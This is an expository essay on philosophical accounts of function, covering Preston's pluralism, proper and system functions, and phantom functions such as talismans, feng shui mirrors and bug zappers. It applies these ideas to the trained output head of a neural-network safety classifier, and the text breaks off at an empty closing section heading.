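# Phantom functions and Preston's pluralism applied to neural network components

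## What a function is, and what a trained network component is

In philosophy, a thing's function is roughly the job it has. A heart's function is to pump blood, and a can opener's is to open cans. The word covers both what a thing does and what it is for, which are usually the same. They differ for a fertility talisman, which people make, buy and copy to promote fertility, although no talisman can do so. If promoting fertility is still its function, philosophers call that a phantom function, because no talisman could ever perform it. The idea belongs to a debate about artifacts in which Beth Preston, who holds that artifacts have two kinds of function, is a central figure.

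Developers of neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, can run into a case that looks similar. They add a part to a network to do a certain job, name it after that job and train it, but the trained part may do something else. To decide whether it still has the function they intended, we need an account of functions and some idea of how a part of a network comes to do anything.

### What a thing does and what it is for

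A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise. Both effects are regular, and doctors even use the noise to diagnose disease. But the heart's function is to pump blood, and the noise is a by-product. A theory of functions has to explain this difference.

Larry Wright proposed an answer in a 1973 article that re-oriented the whole debate, according to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*. Wright's formula is that Z is the function of X when X is there because it does Z, where "does" means "results in". The formula is correct for hearts, whose function is pumping rather than thumping, if we accept that they are there because they pump. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, objected that this is not true in any ordinary causal sense of "because", and that a special sense would need explaining as badly as "function" does. Wright also declined to read the formula as a claim about what earlier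 things like X had done, which leaves it unclear how an effect X has now could explain why X is here now.

Cummins drops the question of why the thing is there. Giving a function can answer that question for an artifact, he thinks: the upright pointer of a sundial is there because somebody believed it would cast a shadow and tell the time. Even then the belief does the causal work, and nobody put hearts where they are. What a function explains in science, on his account, is how a larger system manages to do something. The definition has two conditions. Take a system *s* that can do ψ, and an analysis *A* of how it does so. A part *x* has the function of doing φ in *s*, relative to *A*, when

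1. *x* is capable of doing φ in *s*, and
2. *A* adequately explains the capacity of *s* to do ψ, in part by citing the capacity of *x* to do φ.

The circulatory system can carry food, oxygen and waste around the body. The heart's capacity to pump helps explain how the system does this, so pumping is a function of the heart.

Cummins acknowledges that the heart's noise poses some difficulty for this account, because one could write a parallel analysis of the body's "circulatory noise", to which the heart contributes the throb. He replies that such an analysis explains very little, since small sounds merely add up to a larger one. An analysis is more useful when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the whole's, or different in kind, so that most of the explanation lies in how the parts are organised. The line between functions and mere effects is therefore a matter of degree, which Cummins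 accepts. Functions also depend on which capacity someone wants to explain. If a psychologist found that a steady heartbeat soothes people, then making noise would be a function of the heart in an analysis of that soothing effect.

Ruth Millikan went the other way and made history the whole basis of the matter. For Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, an item has F as its "proper function", roughly, when it is a copy of earlier items that actually performed F, thanks in part to the properties since copied, and when it exists because they performed it. A heart is for pumping because ancestral hearts pumped, and their pumping helped to spread the genes that build hearts. The ancestors' hearts thumped too, but that did nothing to spread the genes. (Millikan has a second route to a function, for new things whose producer has a function of its own, such as a human intention.)

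Millikan's definition has a consequence that many readers find hard to accept. Suppose some molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of a living person. The double's heart would pump, and on Cummins's definition pumping would be its function. On Millikan's definition the heart would have no proper function, because it has no ancestors. Millikan accepts this. She replies that her definition, like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, describes what underlies the actual cases, so people's judgments about imaginary cases don't refute it. The strength of this reply depends on whether history does underlie the actual cases, and her best evidence that it does comes from things that fail to perform their functions.

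A heart too diseased to pump lacks the capacity that Cummins's first condition requires, so on his account pumping is not its function. The heart is therefore not malfunctioning, just as a liver is not malfunctioning when it doesn't pump. On Millikan's account the diseased heart is malfunctioning, because its function depends on its ancestry, which disease doesn't change. It exists because the hearts it descends from pumped, so pumping is still its function.

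Millikan argues that other repairs do not work. Resemblance to hearts that pump is not enough to class the diseased heart with them, because a piece of driftwood can closely resemble an oar without being one. Appealing to what the typical member of a kind does also fails, because a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate, even though that is its purpose. Wright, in a related formula for goal-directed behaviour, loosened "brings about" to "tends to bring about", but Millikan sees only arbitrary ways to decide how strong a tendency has to be before it counts.

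A history-based account must still explain what makes a broken heart a heart, so that the history of hearts applies to it. Paul Sheldon Davies argued that these accounts cannot do this and so make malfunction impossible after all. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction defended*, agrees that they need adjusting but thinks an adjusted version meets the objection. The advantage of history-based accounts seems to be that they can allow for failure, given some further work on what belongs to a kind, while accounts based on present capacities rule it out from the start.

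Versions of both accounts have dominated the philosophical literature since the 1980s, according to The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions*. One describes a thing's *proper function*, which is what it is supposed to do and the standard for judging that it has failed. The other describes its *system function*, which is what it in fact contributes to a larger system, whatever its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* ties malfunction to proper function. A plate that breaks under a potted plant may disappoint its owner, but it has not malfunctioned, because holding plants was never its proper function.

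Artifacts also have an *intended function*, which is what a designer, maker or user means the thing to do. Cummins recognized that people often call this simply "the function". He noted that a device can be intended to prevent accidents without being able to prevent any, and that in some contexts it is quite proper to say that preventing accidents is its function. He set this usage aside as no help to science, partly because there are things, such as complex computers, whose "real and intended function diverge".

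### How a part of a network comes to do anything

A neural network is a program made of simple units, often called neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it came along, adds up the results and passes a number on. Once these connection strengths, called *weights*, are fixed, they determine what output the network gives for any input. The weights come from training rather than being written by hand. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the training procedure adjusts them whenever the network makes mistakes, and the layers come to pick out patterns as a result.

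One example is a *safety classifier*, a model or part of a model that developers use to flag harmful requests or outputs. Some classifiers check the user's request. Others check the main model's answer, either once it is finished or piece by piece as it is produced (*SalamahBench*, 2026). *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier that checks each request before it reaches the main model and gives a final verdict of "safe" or "unsafe".

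Imagine a plain version of such a classifier. A language model that has already had a first round of training on a great deal of text turns each request into a list of numbers, *h*. A small final layer, the *output head*, turns the list into a single number *p* between 0 and 1, which the developers read as the probability that the request is harmful. If *p* is above some threshold, the system blocks the request. (HaloGuard itself works differently and writes its label out as text, without a fixed head of this kind.) The head multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

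p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

To train it, the developers collect requests and label each one: *y* = 1 for harmful, *y* = 0 for harmless. They also choose a *loss*, a formula that scores how wrong an output is. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for one request is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Suppose the label is "harmful". If the head outputs 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it outputs 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than mild doubt.

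*Gradient descent* is the method for bringing the loss down. For every weight, the training program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step and ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss. For the head above, the slope is (p − y)h, the error multiplied by the incoming number. Suppose the head has a single weight, the weight and *b* are both 0, and *h* is 2 for a harmful request. The head gives *p* = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The slope is (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, so a step of size 0.1 moves the weight from 0 to 0.1. The head now gives about 0.55 for the same request, and the loss falls to 0.60. Training repeats this over many examples and, in a large network, over billions of weights.

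Harm enters this arithmetic only through the 1s and 0s that somebody attached to the examples. The same program would run equally well if the 1s marked requests that mention cats. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that a traditional classifier is never trained on the written safety policy itself. People or models apply the policy to label examples, and the classifier has to infer it from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the rest. The classifier can lower its loss by using any difference between the two groups that helps predict the labels, whether or not that difference has much to do with harm.

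Developers choose the *architecture* (which units there are and how they connect), the data and the loss, and the training procedure then produces the weights. In software, these choices can be literal settings. The documentation of MMPretrain, a toolkit for building classifiers, lists options for the loss (cross-entropy by default), the training procedure and whether to start from previously trained weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) similarly says that the company's researchers design the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that emerge.

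A *component* is a part of a network identified by its place in the architecture, such as a single unit, a larger module or an output head. The architecture is set before training, so a component can have a name and a purpose before it does anything useful. For example, in *Some weights of LayoutLMForSequenceClassification were not initialized from the model checkpoint*, the user alexneakameni posted a warning that appeared on loading LayoutLM, a Microsoft model for reading documents. The stored model had no weights for the layer called "classifier", which had not yet learned to classify anything, so the software filled the layer with new starting values and advised the user to train the model on a task before relying on its predictions.

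The head of the imagined safety classifier starts out in the same state. Developers usually set the initial weights to small random numbers. The untrained head still gives a value of *p* for every request, and a threshold still lets some requests through and blocks others, but whether a request is blocked has nothing to do with whether it is harmful. The developers intend the head to detect harm, but by Cummins's definition that cannot yet be its function, because it has no capacity to do so.

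The name is no better as evidence after training. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that inspecting a language model's training objective, architecture or parameters will not reveal which functional capacities it has. They recommend experiments in which researchers change something inside the network and observe the effect on its output. The label "harm detector" in the code records what the developers wanted, and they could have written it before training began.

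## Preston's two kinds of function

Beth Preston argued in a 1998 article, "Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?", that Millikan's and Cummins's apparently rival accounts of function answer different questions and that we need both. Philosophers call this view pluralism about function. Her book *A Philosophy of Material Culture* (2013) keeps the two kinds of function and says more about where artifacts get them. In a review with the same title, Allen describes the book as one long argument against putting people's intentions before the artifacts themselves.

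### What a plate is for and what else it does

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the two kinds with plates. A plate's proper function is to hold food for serving or eating. Plates also have system functions when people use them as saucers under potted plants or stack them to press the moisture out of tofu or slices of eggplant.

Preston uses Millikan's history-based account of proper functions, except for one part that she rejects. A new plate is for holding food because potters and factories modelled it on earlier plates, which they kept making largely because those plates held food. No such history connects plates with tofu. The account also requires success, because people can copy plates for holding food only if some plates actually hold it. Fertility talismans don't meet this requirement, which is why phantom functions are a problem for accounts of this kind.

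Millikan, in *Biofunctions* (2002), sets a stricter requirement that, roughly, the features that produce the effect must have won out over actual competitors. This fits hearts and wings better than plates. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, points out, citing Preston among others, that people often copy an artifact simply because it is useful, whether or not a worse version is available. For example, an umbrella would still be for keeping off rain even if no one had ever sold any other model.

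Preston relies on Cummins for system functions, so we need a larger system to which the plate contributes. When the plate is under the pot, the system consists of a plant in a pot with a hole in the bottom, the plate, a windowsill and someone with a watering can. We want to explain how the plant can get its water while the sill stays dry. The plate is part of the explanation because it catches what runs out of the hole, and its raised rim matters for this. In the tofu press, the plate's weight presses the tofu and the rim is irrelevant, so the plate has a different system function there, which depends on a different feature.

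According to MacIntyre (2015), whose *Material Culture and Technological Determinism* sets out Preston's view at length, the rest of the system can include other tools, people's attitudes or social relations. It may include somebody's intention, but it need not. System functions still do not allow for malfunction. In Millikan's example, a cloud that passes over without raining has not malfunctioned as a part of the rain cycle.

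At one point MacIntyre takes the 1998 article to mean that artifacts have only system functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia and Artiga take Preston to hold that artifacts have both kinds of function, which is certainly the view in the 2013 book.

When a plate holds food at dinner, it does what people have long copied plates for, and it also contributes to serving a meal. Holding food therefore seems to be its function in both of Preston's senses. Artiga objects that, on this account, a hammer has two functions with the same content, driving nails, one because of its history and the other because of what it now contributes to a larger system. Other things being equal, Artiga argues, we should prefer a theory that gives "function" a single sense when we apply it to artifacts.

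Preston can answer that the two functions rest on different facts, and that one can change without the other. If the head comes off the hammer, the hammer can no longer drive nails, so it has lost the system function. But its ancestry hasn't changed, so it is still supposed to drive nails, which is why we call it broken. A critic could insist that the hammer has lost only a capacity, which should not be called a "function". This is harder to say of the plate under the pot, because people naturally say that it functions as a saucer even though its contribution has no history behind it.

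A single account that handled all these cases would still be simpler than Preston's pluralism. Artiga offers one, but ranks this kind of simplicity below every other requirement on a theory of artifact functions. In Artiga's view, a theory that lacked only simplicity would be less than ideal but would have no serious problem. Artiga's main objection is that neither of Preston's two kinds of function covers phantom functions.

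### Why Preston keeps both

We can set out Preston's argument for pluralism in five steps:

1. People ask two different questions about things with functions: why the things are there, and how they help a larger system to work.
2. Proper functions answer the question of why the things are there, and system functions answer the question of how they help.
3. Many things have a function of one kind with no matching function of the other kind.
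4. Attempts to make one kind do the work of both have failed.
5. A theory of functions therefore needs both kinds.

The steps about explanation are fairly easy to accept. The history of plates explains why there are plates in the cupboard, but not how the windowsill stays dry. An analysis of the watering arrangement explains the dry sill. It doesn't explain why there are plates, since the household would own them even if it had no plants. In the 1998 article, which MacIntyre quotes, Preston ties system functions to "compositional analyses" of what systems can do and proper functions to "causal-historical accounts" of why things are there.

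A thing can also have one kind of function without the other. The headless hammer still has its proper function but has lost the matching system function, while the plates in the tofu press have a system function with no matching proper function. Biologists call a trait an *exaptation* if it is now useful for something natural selection did not originally favour it for. *Pluralism, Pragmatism and Functional Explanations* (Shaw, 2016) reports an example from the dispute between Preston and Millikan: sea turtles began to dig holes with flippers that had evolved for swimming.

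New uses of this sort are far more common among artifacts than in nature. Preston's explanation, as Allen describes it, is that things of many shapes can do the same job, and a thing of one shape can do many jobs. The job a designer has in mind therefore never fully determines an artifact's shape, nor does the shape ever fully determine how people will use it.

The most disputed step concerns attempts to use only one kind of function. With system functions alone, we can't explain malfunction, as we saw with the diseased heart. The opposite strategy is to extend proper functions to cover new uses as well. Preston thinks Millikan tried this, starting from what Millikan calls derived proper functions.

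Millikan defines derived proper functions as functions that a thing gets from whatever produced it. If a device has the function of bringing about F, and normally does so by producing an item of a certain sort, then the item has F as a derived proper function, even if nothing quite like it has existed before. The usual example is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has ever had. Although the shade has no history of its own, it gets the function of camouflage from the mechanism that produced it, whose historical function is to hide chameleons by matching their skin to the background.

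Preston takes Millikan to have expanded her account further to deal with exaptations. On the expanded account, MacIntyre explains, a thing can get a derived function merely because some device uses it. Preston objects that noses would then have the function of holding up eyeglasses, because glasses have the function of correcting vision and use a nose to do it. But a nose that glasses keep slipping off is not defective.

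Preston argues that this leaves Millikan with a dilemma. If she keeps the expanded version, functions no longer depend on the history of selection that gave them a standard for failure. If she drops it, exaptations and most novel uses of artifacts fall outside her theory. Preston advises her to drop it and let system functions cover those cases.

Millikan replied in "Wings, Spoons, Pills, and Quills" (1999). MacIntyre reports that Millikan calls herself a "staunch pluralist" who had accepted system functions all along. Millikan says that Preston conflates system functions with exaptations, although traits that evolved for their present use have system functions too. For instance, a heart's pumping both explains why hearts are there and contributes to circulation now. Millikan adds that she never meant the expanded functions to count as proper functions.

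If she is right about that, Preston's example of the nose does not count against Millikan's theory, and MacIntyre concludes that Millikan has met the objection about exaptation. But pluralism survives, because Millikan avoids the dilemma by agreeing that being used is not enough to give something a proper function. We then need another way to describe what the nose does for the glasses, and "system function" is a good one.

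The remaining dispute is over how many functions lack a history. Millikan thinks few do. In *Biofunctions* she discusses a dog that has learned to fetch the newspaper, a case on which she and Preston disagree. Carrying things is already a proper function of dogs' mouths, so she counts carrying newspapers as the old function in a new setting. Her general rule, which she also applies to system functions, is to describe a function in the broadest terms that still explain how the thing works. Under this rule, many apparently new functions turn out to be old ones. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, similarly argues that critics who say history-based accounts cannot give functions to new traits have commonly misunderstood this part of the theory.

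The same reasoning might cover the plate under the pot, which is still holding something. It doesn't cover the plates in the tofu press, because they are used for their weight, and the weight of earlier plates did nothing to keep plates in production. Preston needs only some cases like this for her argument, and they are common in kitchens and workshops.

Millikan also objects that system functions are too indefinite on their own. They depend on what we want to explain, as Cummins accepted, and on what we count as normal operation. For example, if a shaking floor happens to agitate the clothes in a washing machine, we must decide whether the floor is part of how the machine works. Millikan says the machine alone does not determine the answer. She argued in 1999 that, for organisms, only proper functions can set limits that aren't arbitrary.

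Preston can grant that people have to make these choices. Once they have chosen to explain why the windowsill is dry, whether the plate helps to keep it dry is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on the history of plates. The complaint does show that a thing's "system function" means little until someone has named the system and what the function is supposed to explain.

Shaw has a different worry, that a later attempt to make do with one kind of function may succeed even if every attempt so far has failed. Shaw concludes that we should accept pluralism on practical grounds, keeping both notions for as long as merging them would let us explain less. That seems to be the most the argument can support, and it is enough for Preston's purposes.

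### How a new use becomes a proper function

A system function can turn into a proper function. When someone puts an artifact to a new use and it works, it has a system function in that use. Other people take up the use and in time start to buy or make the artifact for that purpose, and manufacturers produce more of it. The new use becomes a proper function once people are making copies of earlier items partly because those items did the new job.

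MacIntyre mentions plastic bottles that became bird feeders. If someone hangs an old drinks bottle in a tree and fills it with seed, the bottle has a system function as a feeder, but its proper function is still to hold drinks. If a factory makes bottles as bird feeders because earlier ones worked well, the new bottles have feeding birds as their proper function. A bottle from this factory is defective if it won't let the seed out, but a drinks bottle with the same problem is not.

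Another of MacIntyre's examples is Play-Doh, which began as a putty for cleaning wallpaper and became a children's toy. MacIntyre asks whether it now has two proper functions or the newer one has replaced the older. Preston's account does not require a definite answer. Millikan sees no benefit, in the case of biological traits, in fixing how much an effect must have contributed, or over what period, before it counts as a proper function, and Preston could say the same about Play-Doh.

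The change is driven by a *pattern of use*, meaning what people regularly do with a kind of thing. MacIntyre reports that Preston advises determining an item's function by looking at where and under what conditions people acquire it and what they do with it afterwards. Patterns of use matter because they create demand, which keeps the thing in production. One person's clever idea for using a plate usually doesn't affect how many plates there are.

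Allen doubts that things with so many improvised uses have proper functions. A screwdriver is good for anything that anyone can do well with it, so it seems to Allen that turning screws can't be its special function. Preston's appeal to demand suggests a reply. People often open paint tins with screwdrivers, but shops would soon stop stocking a screwdriver that couldn't turn screws, while one that couldn't open paint tins would probably sell just as well. This reply works only when one use clearly does more than the others to keep the thing in production. It is hard to name such a use for string or sticky tape, so Preston may have to accept that their proper functions are either very general or very numerous.

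### Where intentions come in

The more obvious view is that an artifact has its function because somebody intended it to. Karen Neander holds a version of this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. She says it is enough that a designer believes or hopes the thing will have the desired effect and selects it for that purpose. On this view, someone who knocks in a nail with the heel of a shoe immediately gives the heel that function, even if it has no history of such use.

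Preston asks whose intention is supposed to determine a thing's function. The designer, the manufacturer and the user may all want something different from it. MacIntyre imagines the manager of a hammer factory who has never wanted a nail driven and wants only to make a profit. The hammers are still for driving nails, and the manager's intentions don't explain why. The customers' intentions don't fully explain it either, because customers also intend to prop doors open with hammers.

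Defining functions by intentions also makes it hard to separate proper functions from passing uses. The person with the shoe intends to drive the nail just as much as a person with a hammer does. If only intentions matter, it is unclear why driving nails is the proper function of the hammer but not of the shoe.

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas deal with this by giving designers a special position. On their account, a designer works out a *use plan*, a way of using the artifact to reach some goal, and passes it on to users. The standard uses are those that follow the plan. According to MacIntyre, Preston replies that this idealizes how people learn to use things. People can work a toaster without receiving a plan from its designer. They learn mostly from other users, and otherwise they guess or try things out.

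Preston accepts that potters intend to make plates, but she claims that functions do not start with intentions. Intentions help to carry out the copying that gives plates their proper function, and they can also be part of a system in which a plate has a system function. But people intend to make plates because they live in a culture that has plates, and the culture reproduces the intention along with the plates. Similarly, someone could form the intention to put a plate under a potted plant only in a culture that has both. Preston therefore concludes, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, that we should stop asking whether people's purposes or proper functions have priority.

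Preston's evidence comes from research in cognitive anthropology on *apprenticeship learning*, in which children learn to handle everyday things alongside adults who already know how. They start with small parts of a task and work up to doing all of it. Adults who meet an unfamiliar object also rely heavily on imitation and trial and error. She holds that people first come to represent what things are for through this kind of practice, and that learning from explanations or just from watching depends on it. A child is around wastepaper baskets with paper in them long before being able to think about what they are for. So the ideas about functions that people later bring to designing and making things come largely from things that already existed.

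This is good evidence about where most people's ideas of functions come from, but it doesn't show that intentions can't fix functions. An intention could come from the surrounding culture and still settle what a new object is for. In Millikan's theory, human intentions have histories of their own, and their function is to produce things that serve the purposes they contain. If someone sets out to make a can opener, the result has opening cans as a derived proper function, even if it works in a completely new way or doesn't work at all. Preston leaves out this part of Millikan's theory.

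Millikan's 1999 paper defends her account of proper functions against Preston. According to MacIntyre, she objects that Preston treats users as the source of an artifact's derived functions, whereas Millikan holds that the source is the maker. If functions came from users, a carefully designed new can opener that nobody ever used would not be a can opener in any sense, which Millikan takes to count against Preston's reading. On Millikan's view, a user's purpose on a particular occasion belongs to the user's behaviour and not to the tool, so putting a plate under a pot has a purpose but does not give the plate a new proper function.

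Preston can accept this correction about what Millikan meant and still ask why makers should have this privilege. The hammer manufacturer is a maker too, and Play-Doh became a toy even though its original maker had another purpose for it. She also loses little by doing without derived functions for familiar artifacts, since the maker's intention and the history of copying usually give them the same function. Artiga objects that this overlap doubles functions in Millikan's theory, because an umbrella would have the function of keeping off rain once from its history and again from its maker. The two theories differ most over a novel prototype, which has no ancestors and so can get a proper function only from its maker's intention. Millikan gives it one on that basis, while Preston accepts that it has none.

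## Phantom functions and the criterion Preston gives for them

Suppose a couple keeps a small carved figure by the bed as a fertility talisman. In Preston's terms, promoting fertility is the figure's phantom function. By Preston's 2009 definition, quoted in Koslicki's *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority* (2023), a phantom function arises when people regularly reproduce a type of artifact to serve some function, but no example "has ever been structurally capable of performing that function" or ever will be. A broken corkscrew doesn't fit this definition, because other corkscrews work.

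### Three claims that cannot all be true

Phantom functions are a problem for history-based accounts because the following claims are inconsistent:

1. Promoting fertility is the proper function of fertility talismans.
2. Things of a given kind have a proper function only if people copied earlier things of that kind because those things performed it.
3. No fertility talisman has ever promoted fertility.

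If talismans have the proper function of promoting fertility, and proper functions require past success, then some talismans must have promoted fertility. But none ever did. Any two of these three claims could be true together, so we need to give up only one.

Fertility talismans seem to have always failed, but a talisman might calm an anxious couple and so make conception a little more likely. If so, fertility talismans would not have a phantom function, but the same problem would arise with Artiga's example of the nazar. This is an eye-shaped amulet that people in many countries use as protection against the evil eye. There is no evil eye, so no nazar has ever protected anyone from it.

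We must therefore either deny that talismans have the function or stop requiring past success. Neither intention-based theories of function nor Millikan's derived proper functions require past success, but Preston has rejected both, so the problem is harder for her.

System functions don't help either, because the talisman would have to be able to promote fertility, and it can't. If the system is the couple and everything in their bedroom, an explanation of how they conceived a child will cite facts about their two bodies and won't mention the talisman.

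The talisman may have other system functions, such as reassuring the couple. Artiga's example is a totem pole, which strengthens a group's sense of identity even if nobody in the group intends it to. Such effects are real, but people don't make talismans for them. Koslicki makes a similar point about amulets against evil spirits. The amulets make their wearers believe they are protected, but people don't make or wear them to produce that belief.

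### Why not say that talismans have no function?

Preston accepts that some artifacts have no function. Koslicki imagines an inventor who thinks of a new way to open cans and builds the first device meant to do it, but the device doesn't work. It has no ancestors, so it has no proper function on Preston's account. It can't open cans in the new way, so it doesn't have that system function either. Preston writes in her 2013 book that a failed prototype of this sort "has no function, either proper or system".

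This verdict is fairly easy to accept. We can still say that the inventor hoped the device would open cans, and nobody else has used it or copied it, so there is little more to explain. Talismans are different, because there is a whole practice of making and using them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on artifacts, Preston concludes that denying their function is "nowhere near as plausible" as denying the function of a failed prototype, because such things are so common. They include amulets, religious artifacts, and medicines and supplements that have no effect. (In *Artifact-Functions*, Koslicki and Massin (2025) use the term "faith-based artifacts".) A theory that denied that any of these had the function people make them for would be wrong, or at least surprising, about a large part of what people make.

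I don't think numbers can settle the matter, though.

Many people can be wrong about the same thing, and people who are wrong about whether talismans work might also be wrong about what talismans are for. A better reason is that proper functions, in Preston's theory, are meant to explain why things of a given kind exist. Any good explanation of why fertility talismans exist must mention fertility. Saying that people make them for reassurance isn't enough, because talismans reassure only people who already think they promote fertility.

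### Patterns of use instead of success

In *A Philosophy of Material Culture*, Preston still holds that talismans have a proper function but drops the requirement of past success. MacIntyre quotes her on the general problem of how an account that relies on reproduction could work "without appeal to successful performance".

In the older account, success explained why people go on making things of a certain kind, and it determined which of a thing's effects was its function. If Preston drops the requirement of success, she needs something else to fill each of these roles.

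Patterns of use create the demand that keeps a thing in production. Success normally matters to this process, but only because it affects what people use and buy, since they tend to stop using things that don't work. If people keep using something that doesn't work, demand for it continues and so does its production.

To fill the second role, Preston turns to what would explain the pattern of use. We look at what people do with things of a certain kind and ask what effect those things would need to have "to make sense of the pattern of use". That effect is their proper function, even if they don't have it. Her full criterion, which Koslicki quotes, comes to this. An item has the proper function of producing an effect E just in case

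1. producing E, whether or not the item really does so, contributes to the best explanation of how people have used past items of its type, and
2. those patterns of use have contributed to the reproduction of such items.

The criterion gives the expected answer for plates. Holding food meets both conditions. Pressing tofu explains what a few cooks do with plates, but it fails the second condition, so it is only a system function.

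The first condition is harder to understand when the effect never happens, because such an effect can't cause anyone to buy a talisman. People presumably buy one because they believe it will work, so the most natural reading of the criterion is that E explains the pattern of use because people expect E. This may seem to bring back the intentions that Preston wanted to keep out of her theory.

According to MacIntyre, Preston answers that proper function depends on patterns of actual use, not on users' intentions. For example, a woman might keep a fertility talisman only because her grandmother carved it. The talisman still has the function of promoting fertility, because her reason for keeping it doesn't explain what people generally do with talismans. Preston can add that people learn what to expect of talismans by growing up in a culture that already has them, just as they learn what plates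 are for. On this view, beliefs are still part of the explanation, but no single person's belief or intention determines the function.

### Talismans, mirrors and bug zappers

To apply the criterion to fertility talismans, we need to know who acquires the talismans and how those people use them. Suppose that couples who want children buy them, keep them by the bed and put them away once a child is born. Decoration might explain why a couple would keep a carved figure in the bedroom, but not why they would put it away after the birth. Promoting fertility would explain both. If carvers make more talismans because couples keep asking for them, the second condition is also met, and promoting fertility is the talismans' proper function.

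Koslicki points out that, on Preston's account, amulets would acquire a new function if later generations stopped believing in them and knowingly made and used them for something else, such as ornament. Until then, their proper function is still to ward off evil spirits, even though their makers and wearers are wrong to think they work.

Some phantom functions end because people discover the mistake. Koslicki borrows the philosopher Paul Griffiths's example of old racing cars, which had tapered tails because designers thought the shape reduced drag. The theory of drag behind the design was false, and designers abandoned the shape when they found this out. On Preston's criterion, reducing drag was the proper function of the tails as long as that expectation kept designers copying them. It is presumably harder to discover that a talisman doesn't work, because many couples who own one have children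 anyway.

Feng shui mirrors are one of Preston's own examples. Feng shui is a Chinese practice of arranging buildings and objects to direct the flow of *qi*, a supposed life energy, and people use the mirrors to deflect bad qi. Unlike a talisman, a mirror has an obvious physical effect, reflecting light, that we might take to be its function. Suppose a family hangs a small mirror above the front door, facing the street and too high for anyone to look into. Deflecting something harmful that would otherwise come through the door explains why they put it there, and reflecting light doesn't. If people generally use these mirrors this way, and that use keeps them in production, then deflecting bad qi is their proper function, and reflecting light is at most part of how people think the mirrors do it.

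Preston's example of the bug zapper is more complicated, because a zapper does kill insects. It uses ultraviolet light to draw them through an electrified wire grid. People buy zappers to get rid of mosquitoes, but according to a Rutgers page on mosquito control, most of the popping sounds come from night-flying moths. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Real Buzz on Blasting Bugs That Bug You* reports a study by Timothy Frick and Douglas Tallamy of the University of Delaware, who found that less than 0.25 per cent of the insects killed were biting insects. According to Artiga, Preston suggests that zappers might even increase the number of mosquitoes nearby.

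Whether a bug zapper has a phantom function depends on which effect we have in mind:

- *Killing insects* is not a phantom function, because zappers do this every night.
- *Killing mosquitoes* is not strictly a phantom function either. Zappers are bad at it, but a mosquito that flies into the grid will die, so they are capable of it.
- *Reducing the number of mosquitoes around the home* is the best candidate. If zappers cannot do this, it fits Preston's definition.

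The criterion supports the third description of what zappers are for. People put them in their gardens in summer because they don't want mosquito bites, and killing moths wouldn't explain that. Killing insects is also part of the explanation, since that is how people expect a zapper to reduce the number of mosquitoes. A zapper can therefore have one proper function that it performs and another that it doesn't. In a kitchen where the problem is flies, killing insects might fully explain why people use one.

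The evidence that the function is a phantom is weaker for zappers than for feng shui mirrors. No change in design would let a mirror deflect bad qi, because bad qi doesn't exist. Tests show that the zappers built and tested so far kill very few biting insects, but they don't rule out a zapper that could reduce the number of mosquitoes in a garden.

Vitamin C, which Preston also mentions, has a similar mixture of functions. The body needs it, so a tablet can prevent a deficiency. But many people take the tablets to prevent colds, which Preston counts as a phantom function.

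### How Preston's view changed

In her 1998 article, Preston required successful performance for a proper function, which ruled out phantom functions, and accepted that people could be wrong about what an artifact is for. Koslicki reports that, on this view, killing mosquitoes was not the proper function of bug zappers, but killing other insects could be, because they succeed at that. Someone who buys a zapper for mosquitoes would therefore be mistaken about its function. Preston's 2013 view counts phantom functions as proper functions, so the buyer is right about the function and mistaken only about whether the zapper can perform it.

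The earlier treatment of zappers has some merit. Killing moths may well help explain why people keep buying zappers, since the owner hears a pop each time an insect dies and may take the insect for a mosquito. A real effect would then be keeping the product on sale, as the older account requires. But this depends on the owner's mistake about which insects are dying, so we would still have to mention mosquitoes to explain the sales.

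Vermaas and Houkes set out four requirements for a theory of artifact functions, including that it should separate proper functions from passing uses and that it should give functions to new inventions. They argued that theories like Preston's, which rely on reproduction and not on intentions, could not give functions to new inventions. In *Of marigold beer*, Preston (2003) replied that intention-based theories, including theirs, could not separate proper functions from passing uses. She suggested that no theory could meet all four requirements and recommended giving up the one about inventions to preserve the social side of artifact functions.

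Artiga takes the 2003 reply to cover phantom functions as well. On this reading, Preston found the intuition that such artifacts have functions appealing, but gave it up because no theory could accommodate everything. However, the exchange seems to have been mainly about new inventions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists it under that problem rather than under phantom functions.

By 2009 Preston was treating phantom functions as a difficulty for theories that require past success. Artiga cites her work from that year for the objection that such theories cannot assign a function to a kind of thing that has never been able to perform it. In *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective*, she criticized the biological side of these theories more generally, arguing that selection does not pick out proper functions correctly and that biological fitness has no counterpart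 among artifacts. She concluded that the only way forward was to study how people reproduce and use things. Her 2013 criterion does this by replacing selection for success with patterns of use.

In her 2013 book, Preston still denies functions to new inventions that don't work, because a failed prototype has no pattern of use that an effect could explain. The debate about talismans continued after she proposed her criterion. Holm's *The Problem of Phantom Functions* (2017) defends her earlier view against the criterion, and Parsons's *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function* (2019) argues that Preston's 1998 theory could already account for phantom functions.

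## Objections to Preston's criterion and rival accounts of the same cases

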